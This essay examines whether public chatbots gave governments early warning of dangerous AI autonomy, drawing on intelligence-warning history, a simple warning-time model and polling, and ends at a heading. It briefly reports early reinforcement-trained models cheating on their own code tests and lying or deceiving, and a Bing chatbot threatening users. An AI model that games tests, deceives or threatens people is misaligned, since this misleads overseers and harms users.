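# Visible Progress in Language Models as Early Warning of Dangerous AI

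## The claim and the two kinds of AI it compares

The early-warning argument about language models is that the world was lucky in how artificial intelligence (AI) developed, because chatbots let the public and governments see what AI could do years before any AI could act dangerously on its own, which left time to prepare. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then adjust to answer questions and carry out tasks. A chatbot is a language model that people can converse with. The best-known one, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022.

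The visible progress of language models is lucky compared with another path AI could have taken. In the late 2010s, several leading laboratories expected general-purpose AI to grow out of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to take actions that earn a high score. The most famous is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. If such agents had become generally capable first, a laboratory might have brought one most of the way to dangerous autonomy with few signs visible to outsiders. Dangerous autonomy is the ability to pursue aims over long periods without supervision, well enough to cause severe harm that people could not readily stop.

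If public release produced the warning, a company that keeps its best models for its own use removes part of that warning. Governments would then need another way to find out what those models can do.

### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts with no knowledge of its task. It acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, David Silver (2016) explained how DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, applied the method to Atari 2600 games. At each step the agent received the pixels on the screen and a reward based on the score, then chose a joystick movement. A neural network, which is a large web of simple computing units, guided the choice. Training such a network means adjusting its weights, the strengths of the connections between units.

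For each possible movement, the network estimated Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect from now on if it takes action a in situation s. Training adjusted the network's weights to bring these estimates closer to the rewards the agent received in play. Earlier attempts to combine neural networks with reinforcement learning had mostly failed because the learning was unstable. DeepMind made it more stable by storing the agent's past experiences and training the network on random samples of them. DeepMind trained a separate agent for each of 50 games without giving it the rules, and almost half of the agents reached human level.

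A program learning a board game can act as its own opponent. The philosopher Toby Ord describes how this works in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), using AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. The network suggests promising moves, and a search program follows them many moves ahead to find better moves than the network would pick alone. The developers then train the network to pick those better moves itself, and the improved network guides a stronger search in the next round. The cycle can go on until the network has nothing more to learn from the search. It needs computers and a set of rules, but no contact with anyone outside the laboratory.

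### Why general AI seemed likely to come from games

Games suited this research because the score defines success and a computer can practise around the clock, but few researchers saw games as the end goal. Silver described DeepMind's goal as agents with human-level performance and generality, and OpenAI, then a small research organisation, had much the same aim. In a June 2016 list of technical goals, OpenAI proposed to measure progress by how well an agent achieved its user's goals in a wide range of environments, and it planned to solve many different games with a single agent. It was less hopeful about conversation, for which it saw no promising algorithms yet.

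Six months later, OpenAI released *Universe* (2016), a platform of about a thousand games, websites and other programs. An agent in Universe looked at the pixels on a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person does. OpenAI thought existing agents were limited because they began every task from scratch and acted at random through tens of millions of trials. An agent that had met enough different tasks might carry its experience over to new ones, and OpenAI thought that an agent able to master unfamiliar environments quickly would be "a major step towards general intelligence". Discussing the launch in *Issue 19* of the newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI, suggested that competition in AI was shifting to environments and computation, although the received wisdom was still that data mattered most.

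The expectation lasted for some years. In 2019 OpenAI's software beat the professional team OG at the video game Dota 2. According to Quartz's *OpenAI bots just trounced pro players of “Dota 2.” Now what?*, OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman described the real aim as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn a wide variety of new tasks much as people do. In July 2021, DeepMind (2021) still presented an agent trained in a large range of simulated games as an important step towards more general agents.

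All of these statements come from laboratories that had put much of their effort into the method, so they are good evidence of what the leading builders hoped for but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. OpenAI was also training language models by 2019. Its Universe announcement had described a limitation of the game-playing systems. AlphaGo could easily beat the reader at Go, but nobody could explain the rules of a different board game to it and expect it to play.

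### How a language model learns

Language models filled that gap using the static datasets that Clark had expected to matter less. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of text and predicts each next word (in practice, often a fragment of a word) from the words before it. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it assigns to the word that actually follows. Because grammar and facts help with prediction, the model learns a good deal of both without anyone programming them in. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

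The second stage, post-training, makes this text predictor useful. Developers train the model further on examples from the field they care about. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer or for verifiably correct answers, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or working code. Developers may then add software that lets the model browse the web, keep notes and operate a computer. The result, which people in the industry call an AI agent, can pursue a goal through many steps with little help.

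So reinforcement learning belongs to both kinds of system, and its share in language models has grown. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) at Anthropic, recalled that the first language models to receive large amounts of reinforcement learning showed worrying behaviour: one tended to cheat on the tests of its own code, and others lied or deceived at high rates. Later models behaved considerably better by the measures Leike's team used. Today's leading systems are therefore language models that have also been trained through a great deal of trial and error. The early-warning argument mainly compares the order in which abilities arrive. Fluent, widely available models came first and strong agents came later, whereas on the other path the agents would have come first, and language perhaps last.

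The text-first sequence matters for early warning for two reasons. A model trained on human writing produces text that people without technical training can read and, to some extent, judge. It is also useful enough to sell long before it is reliable. An agent halfway through learning to act in many simulated worlds may have little to offer customers, so its developers have less reason to show it to anyone.

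### Where the claim comes from

No single text contains the whole argument. Its parts come from people with different aims, and some of them would not accept the conclusion.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed how the largest threats to humanity's survival had changed since he wrote *The Precipice*. The first change he named in AI was the shift from game-playing agents to language models. The game-playing agents pushed towards victory however an opponent tried to stop them, and they fitted the book's main scenario, in which a powerful agent pursues a goal that people do not share. That scenario no longer applied directly to language models, which are not inherently agents, although Ord expected that people would manage to build agents out of them. Language models had also been trained on something like a trillion words, including many human judgements of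 human conduct, whereas the game-playing agents had no knowledge of human values. Ord thought that with language models the difficulty had moved from teaching them about ethics to making them care about it.

Ord also saw several drawbacks. Training on nearly everything people had written made abilities rise very fast. He thought they might level off near the human range unless a new approach emerged, and the heavy use of reinforcement learning since then is such an approach. Language models also need so much computing power that once-cautious laboratories came to depend on large companies, which wanted products quickly. In 2023 the race between laboratories became one between the largest companies on Earth, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that sent threatening messages to some users, and Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and pushing language models into products.

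Ord discusses warning as part of governance. He said that public access to ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 quickly raised awareness of how far AI had come and concern about its risks, and that a burst of government activity followed within the year. But he dated the start of the change in government to the American controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. He said that the shift to language models had "quite mixed effects" overall, and that the racing was bad and the improved governance good. Ord thus credits public access with a real benefit but stops well short of calling the world lucky. He also did not ask in that talk how governments would have behaved if the game-playing agents had remained the most advanced AI.

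Ord came closer to that question a year later, in the essay for Forethought, when he considered what would happen if companies improved their language models internally with a cycle like AlphaGo Zero's. They might make their best models substantially more intelligent without anyone outside knowing. The public and policymakers could not try those models, so the range of policies that people regard as acceptable would not shift in response. When the models were eventually released, there would be less regulation and "a more abrupt shock to the world". Ord was clear that nobody knew whether the method would work for language models. But the same reasoning suggests that a game-trained agent developed out of public view would also give less warning.

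OpenAI has made a related argument in defence of iterative deployment, its policy of releasing a series of somewhat stronger models to the public instead of waiting for a much stronger one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks first-hand, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. He thought it would also make it less likely that society will have only one chance to get things right. He added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it hard to plan without experience of real systems.

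OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* ties the policy to a view of how AI progresses. In what OpenAI calls a discontinuous world, AI systems solve toy problems until one suddenly changes everything. People can learn little about that system from today's, so the safe course is to treat today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to deserve. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2, a language model it at first declined to release. In a continuous world, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, each model is a fair guide to the next, and deploying models makes people safer. OpenAI now believes in the continuous world. It observes that people in the field saw ChatGPT's release as either harmful or instructive, depending on which world they expected.

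Much therefore depends on whether progress is continuous, and OpenAI's own documents contain reasons to doubt that it is. Altman wrote in 2023 that even if the transition to AGI started slowly, he expected it to go pretty quickly in the final stages, and that OpenAI would change its deployment plans if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits. OpenAI's later statement allows for models whose risks are unacceptable, which the company might test in secure settings, limit to trusted users, or use to develop tools that it would release instead. Any of these measures may be prudent, but each would let the public see less of AI progress when seeing it mattered most. OpenAI also makes its money by deploying models, which is a reason to check its account against other evidence. Its retrospective, *Ten years*, describes iterative deployment as controversial at the time and counts it among the company's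 best decisions, because early versions let people "form intuitions". By April 2026 Altman had restated the company's principles, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* described iterative deployment as only one part of their approach to safety.

The plainest statement that "we got lucky" is *307th's Shortform*, a short 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI risk. The pseudonymous 307th listed several ways in which large language models had turned out well for alignment. The models speak, and absorb human knowledge and values, long before they are capable enough to take over. Developers can talk to them during training and ask whether the training seems to be instilling bad drives, before those drives are established. Progress depends on scarce computing power, which slows development and limits the number of competitors.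 If clever algorithms mattered most, 307th argued, more groups could join the race and each would have to put all its people on capabilities. Developers can also use examples to guide a language model towards good behaviour, where other methods might require a formal definition of it.

Most of the replies accepted the specific points but named bad luck elsewhere. One objected that neural networks are unusually opaque, and that older AI built from hand-written rules would be far easier to analyse. Another said the world had been equally unlucky in its circumstances, because people working at a breakneck pace may get alignment wrong even if it is easy. Someone answered that an earlier LessWrong user would have been pleased to hear that the two major laboratories knew about the problem and were trying to reduce it, and that commercial pressure exists only because AI has advanced slowly enough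 to become a series of products. Another reply in 307th's thread listed three pieces of bad luck: neural networks are hard to understand, very powerful AI is relatively easy to train and so may come soon, and, worst of all, many people, including some of those building AGI, find the risk inherently implausible.

That last complaint is awkward for anyone who hopes visible progress will persuade people. It also shows that 307th's post is making a very different claim from one about public warning. The post is about what developers can do with a model that talks. A company could hold all those conversations in private, and its alignment researchers would gain the same advantage while voters and ministers learned nothing. For a talking model to work as a warning, someone has to release it, people have to draw the right conclusion from it, and governments have to act as a result.

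### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the early-warning argument needs six premises. Each comes here with the kind of evidence that would count against it.

1. **Outsiders could see what the models could do.** It would count against this if people who used chatbots badly misjudged them, or if the abilities that mattered most did not show up in ordinary conversation.
2. **Ability rose in steps small enough to learn from.** Large, unexpected jumps in dangerous abilities from one model to the next would count against this.
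3. **This came years before dangerous autonomy.** The premise would fail if AI systems became able to cause severe and hard-to-stop harm on their own soon after the public first saw what chatbots could do.
4. **Seeing it made governments act.** Evidence that governments had already planned the same measures, or took them for other reasons such as rivalry with China, would weaken this.
5. **The action was useful.** Measures that governments later dropped or never enforced, or that left people no better protected, would tell against it.
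6. **The alternative path would have given less warning.** It would count against this if game-playing agents drew wide attention too, or if their makers would have had strong reasons to release them early.

If the first three premises are true, a warning was available. The fourth and fifth address whether anybody used it. A person could accept all five and still not see any luck in how AI developed, because governments might have been just as alarmed if game-playing agents had led the progress. Silver reports that an estimated 200 million people watched AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

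The six together also do not prove that language models made the world safer on balance. The releases that informed the public also started a race between companies, which worried Ord, and a race can use up the time that a warning provides.

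## What strategic warning is and how to measure it

Strategic warning is notice of a serious danger early enough to change policy and build defences, but without precise detail about when or how it will strike. The idea comes from the study of surprise attack, a field that grew out of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook she wrote for American intelligence analysts in the early 1970s, Cynthia Grabo (2002) regretted that the term had no single accepted meaning. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, draws seven principles from the literature and practitioners' views, and treats warning and response as one process.

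### How it differs from a tactical warning, a forecast and an accident

Jack Davis (2003), who had worked with the CIA since 1956, distinguished strategic from tactical warning. Tactical warning concerns a particular incident, including who will attack, where, when and how. Strategic warning concerns changes in the level or character of a threat. It reaches leaders before anyone can point to a particular incident, so that they can reconsider how well prepared they are. Davis compared a government to a homeowner, who can seldom know which night a burglar will come but can still fit better locks, outdoor lights and an alarm after noticing that the neighbourhood is becoming a more attractive target.

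A country can have strategic warning of an attack without immediate notice of it. Grabo's 1972 article *Strategic Warning* describes how the Japanese watched Soviet forces build up in the Far East for about seven months from December 1944. They correctly judged that the Soviet Union would attack them in Manchuria and would be ready at any time after 1 August 1945. But their army there had no immediate notice when the attack came, around midnight on 8 August.

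When Grabo wrote her article, the official American definition of strategic warning was notice that hostilities "may be imminent". She thought this was a mistake, because the signs often become scarcer just before an attack. An army can hardly hide the movement of troops and supplies, which happens weeks or months ahead, but it can easily hide the final orders. Attacks also often start late. In a study she cited of 162 operations with planned dates, about 44 per cent started late and 5 per cent early. Analysts therefore have a much better chance of judging whether an enemy is preparing to attack than of judging when it will attack.

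Whether a warning comes true is a poor test of its value, though people usually judge forecasts that way. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year colleagues predicted war, and every year he denied it. He was wrong only twice, about the two world wars. A successful warning can also turn out false, because the attacker may call off the attack on learning that the other side expects it. Davis therefore wanted governments to judge warning by the damage it prevents. On that view, a warning about an unlikely danger can be worth heeding if the harm would be great enough.

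An accident can also alert people, but only after damage has begun. Grabo traces American warning intelligence partly to the shock of Pearl Harbor. Accidents persuade people more easily than inferences do, but the lessons can be narrow or short-lived. Davis writes that after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence leaders first moved more analysts into tactical warning, although he thought the government's larger failure had been in general preparedness. Regan Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, gives an example from Israel. After Egypt surprised Israel in 1973, an official commission recommended more room for dissent among intelligence analysts. Yet Israeli intelligence officials dismissed a Hamas attack plan as "aspirational" 14 months before Hamas attacked in 2023. Waiting for an accident is especially risky with dangerous autonomy, because people may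 be unable to stop the first serious one.

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) apply the idea to technology in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*. They argue that leaders need strategic warning of new technologies and their unintended uses, because it may be too late to shape a technology once it has spread. The comparison with war is limited because nobody sets a date for AI to become dangerous, as a general staff does for an attack, and AI companies advertise much of what an army would hide. But the pattern Grabo described, in which the early preparations are visible and the last ones are not, could recur if companies released their early models and kept the later ones to themselves.

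### Having the signals and being warned

Roberta Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, asked how the United States could have so many signs of danger and still be unprepared. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes and usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves correctly. But the signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, were scattered among several agencies. They were also hard to pick out from the noise, the evidence that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some signals, and secrecy kept others from people who needed them. In Hawaii, as Copple recounts, the Navy received a war warning ten days before the attack and did not share it with the Army's intelligence staff.

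In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling says the danger is "a poverty of expectations", in which officials fixate on a few familiar threats and neglect the likely ones. Chatbots may largely solve the problem of scattered secrets, because anyone can try one, but they do less to change expectations. Someone who assumes that AI will always be a writing aid can use a chatbot every day and never see it as anything else.

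Grabo insisted that a warning is a judgement about what will probably happen, not just a collection of facts. It "does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must know that he has received one. She compared the facts to courtroom testimony, which may or may not convince the jury. Copple describes four steps, set out by the strategist Thomas Mahnken, that lead from an enemy's action to a good response. Intelligence services must observe the action, analysts must interpret it correctly, leaders must decide to act, and their response must be the right one.

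China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 shows how the chain can break in two places. North Korea had invaded the South in June. By late September, American-led United Nations forces were driving the invaders back north, and the question was whether China would step in. P. K. Rose lists the signals in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (2001). By late August, American intelligence in the Far East estimated that China had 246,000 regular troops and 374,000 militia near the Korean border. In September, a senior Chinese officer told the Indian ambassador that China would never let American forces reach its territory, and Indian and British diplomats passed this on to the Americans. Grabo adds that on 3 October, Chinese officials told the same ambassador that their troops would enter Korea if the UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, which divided North and South.

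American analysts had nearly all of this information but drew the wrong conclusion. On 12 October the CIA judged that full-scale Chinese intervention was "not probable in 1950". The first Chinese armies crossed into Korea over the next two days. On 15 October General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, told President Truman that there was little chance of a large-scale intervention. Rose blames the belief, which hardly anyone in Washington questioned, that Moscow made the decisions for every communist state. Since the Soviet Union did not seem ready for a world war, analysts concluded that China would stay out. But China's leaders feared for their own border and decided for themselves. Grabo adds that because the Chinese seemed to do nothing while the North Korean army collapsed, analysts became convinced that the time for effective intervention had passed.

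UN troops first met Chinese forces in Korea on about 26 October, a month before China's main offensive. On 15 November, the committee that judged enemy intentions for the American government reached a conclusion Grabo considers a substantial warning of major intervention, although it could have been clearer and more forceful. But nobody ordered the UN forces to halt their advance or prepare defences. The offensive began on 26 November and was nearly a military disaster for them.

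Washington had signals in October, but it got no warning because the analysts misread them. By November it had a written warning but still made no decision. Grabo had a stake in the account of November because she worked for the government's warning committee from 1950, and she concedes that nobody can say who read the November judgement or believed it. A CIA historian quoted by LAist is more critical of the agency's own part, saying it gave strategic guidance but no tactical warning. Grabo's own rule is that a judgement hardly counts as a warning if it never reaches the people in command.

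### When leaders hear the warning and do not act

Betts put most of the blame for such failures on leaders. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* he argued that they often dismiss correct estimates, so reorganising the intelligence agencies cannot prevent surprise. *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) gives the example of Stalin, who had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941 but believed he could prevent it by not taking defensive measures that might provoke Hitler.

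A warning may fail even when officials believe it. Davis concluded from the public record that intelligence agencies gave strategic warning before 11 September 2001, and that responsible officials received and believed it. They still did not take measures that matched the threat, such as stricter checks on air passengers, because these would have cost money, inconvenienced travellers and upset powerful interests. Davis reports that some observers called this an "inconvenient warning". Visible AI progress might fail to protect people in the same way, since officials can be sincerely worried about AI and still reject every useful measure for similar reasons.

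False alarms also make leaders less responsive to later warnings. Hitler reportedly postponed the attack on Western Europe 29 times before May 1940. According to Grabo, an officer in German counterintelligence told the Dutch of nearly every planned date, including the last. The Dutch ignored the last warning and did not even alert their forces.

Even after a warning convinces decision-makers, they need time to act. Before the 1973 war, Israel counted on 48 hours of clear warning to call up its reserves and move them to the border. Copple writes that its commanders realized only on 5 October that Egypt was not holding another of its yearly exercises. They issued a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, the day Egypt attacked. Israel had less warning than it needed to respond. In foreword extracts reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling lists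 things that tend to delay a response: procrastination, disagreements that prolong decisions, and people's inability to act until they are sure that the moment has come, "which is usually too late".

People who make the early-warning argument about AI hope for a situation like Europe in August 1939, when, in Grabo's view, an ordinary newspaper reader could judge as well as a head of state that war was near. Nobody had to uncover secrets or convince officials of the danger. But she says this was true above all of the last week before the war, so even a danger that is obvious to everyone can leave them little time to respond.

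### A simple model of warning time

A small model can show what determines the amount of warning time. It uses invented numbers for illustration and does not predict when AI will become dangerous. Researchers have modelled warning before. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, for instance, examines an analyst's choice between alerting a leader now and waiting for better evidence, and applies its method to Pearl Harbor. The model here is simpler and does not include an analyst.

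Suppose that the ability of the most advanced AI in any laboratory doubles every *d* months. The public sees each level of ability *L* months after the laboratory reaches it, and this delay is the release lag. At some level outsiders take notice, and AI becomes dangerous at a level that is *k* doublings higher. Start the clock when the laboratory reaches the level that outsiders will notice. They see it at month *L*. The laboratory needs *k* doublings of *d* months each to get from there to the dangerous level, so it arrives at month *kd*. Warning time, *W*, is the interval between these two dates:

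*W* = *kd* − *L*

Institutions also need response time, *R*, to put working protections in place after they recognize a danger. The usable time is *W* − *R*. If this is negative, the protections come too late.

With eight doublings, a doubling time of six months and a release lag of four months, the warning time is 8 × 6 − 4 = 44 months. If faster investment cuts the doubling time to four months, the warning time falls to 8 × 4 − 4 = 28 months, even though the release lag is unchanged. If ability doubles every month and companies hold their models back for 24 months, the warning time is 8 × 1 − 24 = −16 months, so the danger arrives 16 months before outsiders recognise it. The table shows these cases with a response time of 36 months, along with a case in which ability doubles every month but the release lag stays at four months.

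| Doubling time (*d*) | Release lag (*L*) | Warning time (*W*) | Usable time if *R* = 36 | Laboratory's ability as a multiple of the public's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 44 months | 8 months | 1.6 |
| 4 months | 4 months | 28 months | −8 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 months | 4 months | −32 months | 16 |
| 1 month | 24 months | −16 months | −52 months | about 17 million |

With a doubling time of four months, leaders would have more than two years' warning but still be eight months late. The speed of progress affects the amount of warning more than the release lag does. With eight doublings to go, shortening the doubling time by one month reduces warning by eight months, while adding a month to the release lag reduces it by one. Noticing sooner helps most when progress is slow. If AI is legible, meaning that people without technical training can easily see what it can do,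 they might notice one doubling earlier. That would add six months of warning when ability doubles every six months, but only one month when it doubles every month.

The last column of the table shows how a fixed release lag can hide a growing gap. After *t* months, ability in the laboratory has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) and publicly visible ability by 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*), so the ratio between them is 2^(*L*/*d*). With a lag of four months, the laboratory's best model is about 1.6 times as able as the best public one when the doubling time is six months, and 16 times as able if the doubling time falls to one month. A company could then truthfully say that it releases its models as quickly as ever, even though the lag hides four of the eight doublings between notice and danger. The figure of 17 million should not be taken literally, since ability would probably stop doubling at that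 pace long before then, but it shows how little the public models would reveal.

The formula also assumes that an AI system can do harm before release, for instance during internal deployment, when a company uses the model in its own work. If a model could do harm only after release, the lag would delay the danger as much as the recognition, and warning time would be *kd* however long the company held the model back. The importance of the release lag therefore depends on how dangerous a model can be before release.

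Progress may also speed up, as Altman expected it to in the final stages. Suppose that the first four doublings take six months each and the last four take three. The laboratory reaches the dangerous level after 36 months, and the warning time is 32 months. Anyone who had extrapolated from the early pace would have expected 44 months of warning, a year more than they would get.

### What the model leaves out

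Recognition in the model happens at a single moment, but people usually come to it gradually. Nikki Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings fall on a spectrum between full success and complete failure. In the winter of 2021–22, according to Copple, American and British intelligence services warned their governments of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months ahead. But the Ukrainians' resilience still surprised the United States, as the Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* points out. People might likewise see that AI is improving fast but misjudge which of its abilities will cause harm first.

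Different audiences also notice at different times. The invasion of Ukraine caught France and Germany off guard because they had not believed Vladimir Putin was serious. In the model, each audience would have its own value of *k*. With a doubling time of six months and a release lag of four months, engineers who notice ten doublings before the danger have 56 months of warning, and ministers who notice only four doublings before it have 20. The ministers' warning time matters more for new laws, unless the engineers can persuade them sooner.

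Different dangers also begin at different levels of ability. An AI system might help a criminal break into computers well before it could pursue its own aims for months without supervision, and stronger defences would raise the level at which either became a serious threat. Each kind of harm would therefore need its own *k*. Several abilities may also matter to each harm, with no common scale on which to count doublings.

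The model also treats its quantities as independent, but they may not be. Ord worried about a race between companies, and the releases that alert governments also intensify that race. If the race shortened the doubling time from six months to four, the warning would shrink from 44 months to 28. Governments that acted on the warning could lengthen the doubling time again by slowing development.

Finally, a longer warning always scores better under the formula, even though readers' attention fades over time. In October 1969, as Grabo recounts, American analysts began to predict a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos, and they repeated the prediction every week. They dropped it after eight weeks, though they still thought it was right, because the offensive had not come and their readers had begun to question it. They renewed the warning in January, and the North Vietnamese attacked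 in mid-February.

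## What chatbots showed the public, and what they did not

The first premise of the early-warning argument is that outsiders could see what the models could do. This could mean that anyone can use a model, that people without technical training can understand its abilities, that someone who knows today's model can roughly predict the next few, or that people can see its dangers. The last does not follow from the others, because people can know exactly what a model does for them and still not know how it could hurt them. Chatbots did well at giving the public access to models and making their abilities understandable, but much less well at showing how models would develop or what dangers they posed.

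### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The public could have noticed language models more than two years before it did. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in 2020 through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. In January 2022 it added InstructGPT, a version it had trained further to follow instructions. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) reports that OpenAI pitched neither model to the public. AI safety researchers were already studying GPT-3, but people needed a developer's account to try it themselves. They also needed some skill in wording their requests, because the original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received and might follow a question with more questions.

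ChatGPT offered a similar model in a free chat window. Liam Fedus, who helped build it, told MIT Technology Review that the team started from the same language model as InstructGPT and used a similar method, adding some conversational data. The team did not want to oversell it as a fundamental advance. Leike, then at OpenAI, said in that interview that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

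VentureBeat (2023) described the launch of ChatGPT as low-key. Many AI researchers were at a conference in New Orleans, where they had heard rumours about GPT-4. OpenAI announced a new model for developers and then, on 30 November 2022, a demo that Altman called "very much a research release". Within days, technology executives predicted that everything would be different, and Elon Musk wrote, "We are not far from dangerously strong AI."

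The two releases come close to a natural experiment. The model's underlying ability changed little between early and late 2022, while its form and price changed a great deal, and mass attention came only after the changes in form and price. The comparison is imperfect because conversational training made ChatGPT more useful as well as easier to use, and the 2022 models were better than the GPT-3 of 2020. Even so, the difference in public reaction is hard to explain by a jump in ability. Before ChatGPT, the availability of these models alone had given the public very little warning.

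The date of the public's warning depended on a product decision. If OpenAI had put InstructGPT in a free chat window in January 2022, the public might have had ten more months of warning. If it had kept selling only to developers, people might have learned about language models piecemeal, through products that did not mention them. OpenAI did not choose the date with public warning in mind, and its staff did not expect the reaction.

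### How many people noticed, and how worried they were

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, 58 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had heard of it, but only 14 per cent had tried it. *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* (Novak, 2026) reports that by 2026, 44 per cent told Pew that they used ChatGPT. About half used some chatbot, up from a third in the summer of 2024, and a quarter used one every day. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of adults surveyed by Elon University in May had used a language model in the past week. Estimates of use evidently depend on the sample and the wording, but even the lower one means that tens of millions of Americans have tried the technology.

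Pew has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in November 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026. Most of that change happened early. The share who were more concerned than excited was 38 per cent in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52 per cent in both August 2023 and June 2026.

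The timing suggests that ChatGPT, or the news coverage it set off, alerted people. But fewer than one American adult in five had tried it by the summer of 2023, so most of the newly worried must have been reacting to what they had heard. Use of ChatGPT then more than doubled while the share of worried people stayed the same, so trying a chatbot seems, on balance, to have neither frightened nor reassured many people. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults, who grew up with the technology, are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

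Poll results on AI vary with the wording, so Roser compared five surveys with random samples. The table shows three of them, along with an AP-NORC poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and a much larger online survey by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

| Pollster and date | American adults surveyed | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 51,993, online | Fears about AI | 64% job loss; 56% people depending on AI to think |
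| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 1,397, random telephone numbers | More good or more harm | 55% more harm; 34% more good |
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488, random panel | Concerned or excited | 52% more concerned; 9% more excited; 37% equally both |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140, random panel | Pace of development | 64% too quick; 8% too slow |
| Ipsos, October 2026 | 2,545, random panel | Good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad; 2% extremely good |

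Roser also reports another Quinnipiac poll, from September 2026, whose result bears most directly on dangerous autonomy. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That may be right, but the question itself suggests the idea, and someone who thinks the chance is tiny could reasonably be somewhat concerned. The poll also came in the same month as a much-publicised warning from an Anthropic researcher. It is safer to say that most Americans no longer find the idea absurd.

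CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. All of these polls cover only the United States, so they cannot show what people elsewhere concluded from the same chatbots.

### Agreement about the present, disagreement about the future

In August 2026 Anthropic asked the American public and its own staff, who work with the company's models all day, mostly the same questions about what AI can do now and what they expect it to do later. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91 per cent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults.

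According to Park's Korean summary of the study (2026), the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults online, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal poll. The researchers asked about AI's ability to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They told respondents to consider only what was technically possible, whether or not any company would use it. Half of the public sample answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the staff answered questions about 2030.

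This is the best evidence that chatbots made AI's abilities clear to the public, although it probably makes the public look somewhat better informed than it is. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out, so the agreement is between Anthropic's staff and the Americans who felt able to judge. Morning Consult also drew its sample from people who had signed up to take online surveys, and Roser excludes such polls from his comparison because he distrusts that method.

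The disagreement about the future is too large for those flaws to explain. Employed Americans expected, on average, that AI would be able to do 28 per cent of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75 per cent. The researchers found little sign that the two groups had different theories of the economy. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers suggest that the groups differ in their experience of AI. Among Americans who use it at work, 26 per cent said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff.

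Anthropic's employees have also seen several models arrive one after another, which may have taught them to consider how fast AI is improving as well as what it can do now. An occasional user sees only what a chatbot can do at each visit. But the employees are not neutral judges, since people who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to join an AI company, and many would profit if they were right. Outsiders expect less from AI than insiders do, but this gap does not show which group is right. Independent experts, whose forecasts the next section covers, have often disagreed with both.

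Schelling's "poverty of expectations" fits part of this picture, but the American public is not wholly complacent. In one poll, 39 per cent expected a machine to make a Nobel-level discovery within four years. When Morning Consult repeated the questions in late September, the figure had risen to 44 per cent.

### Whether ChatGPT was a fire alarm

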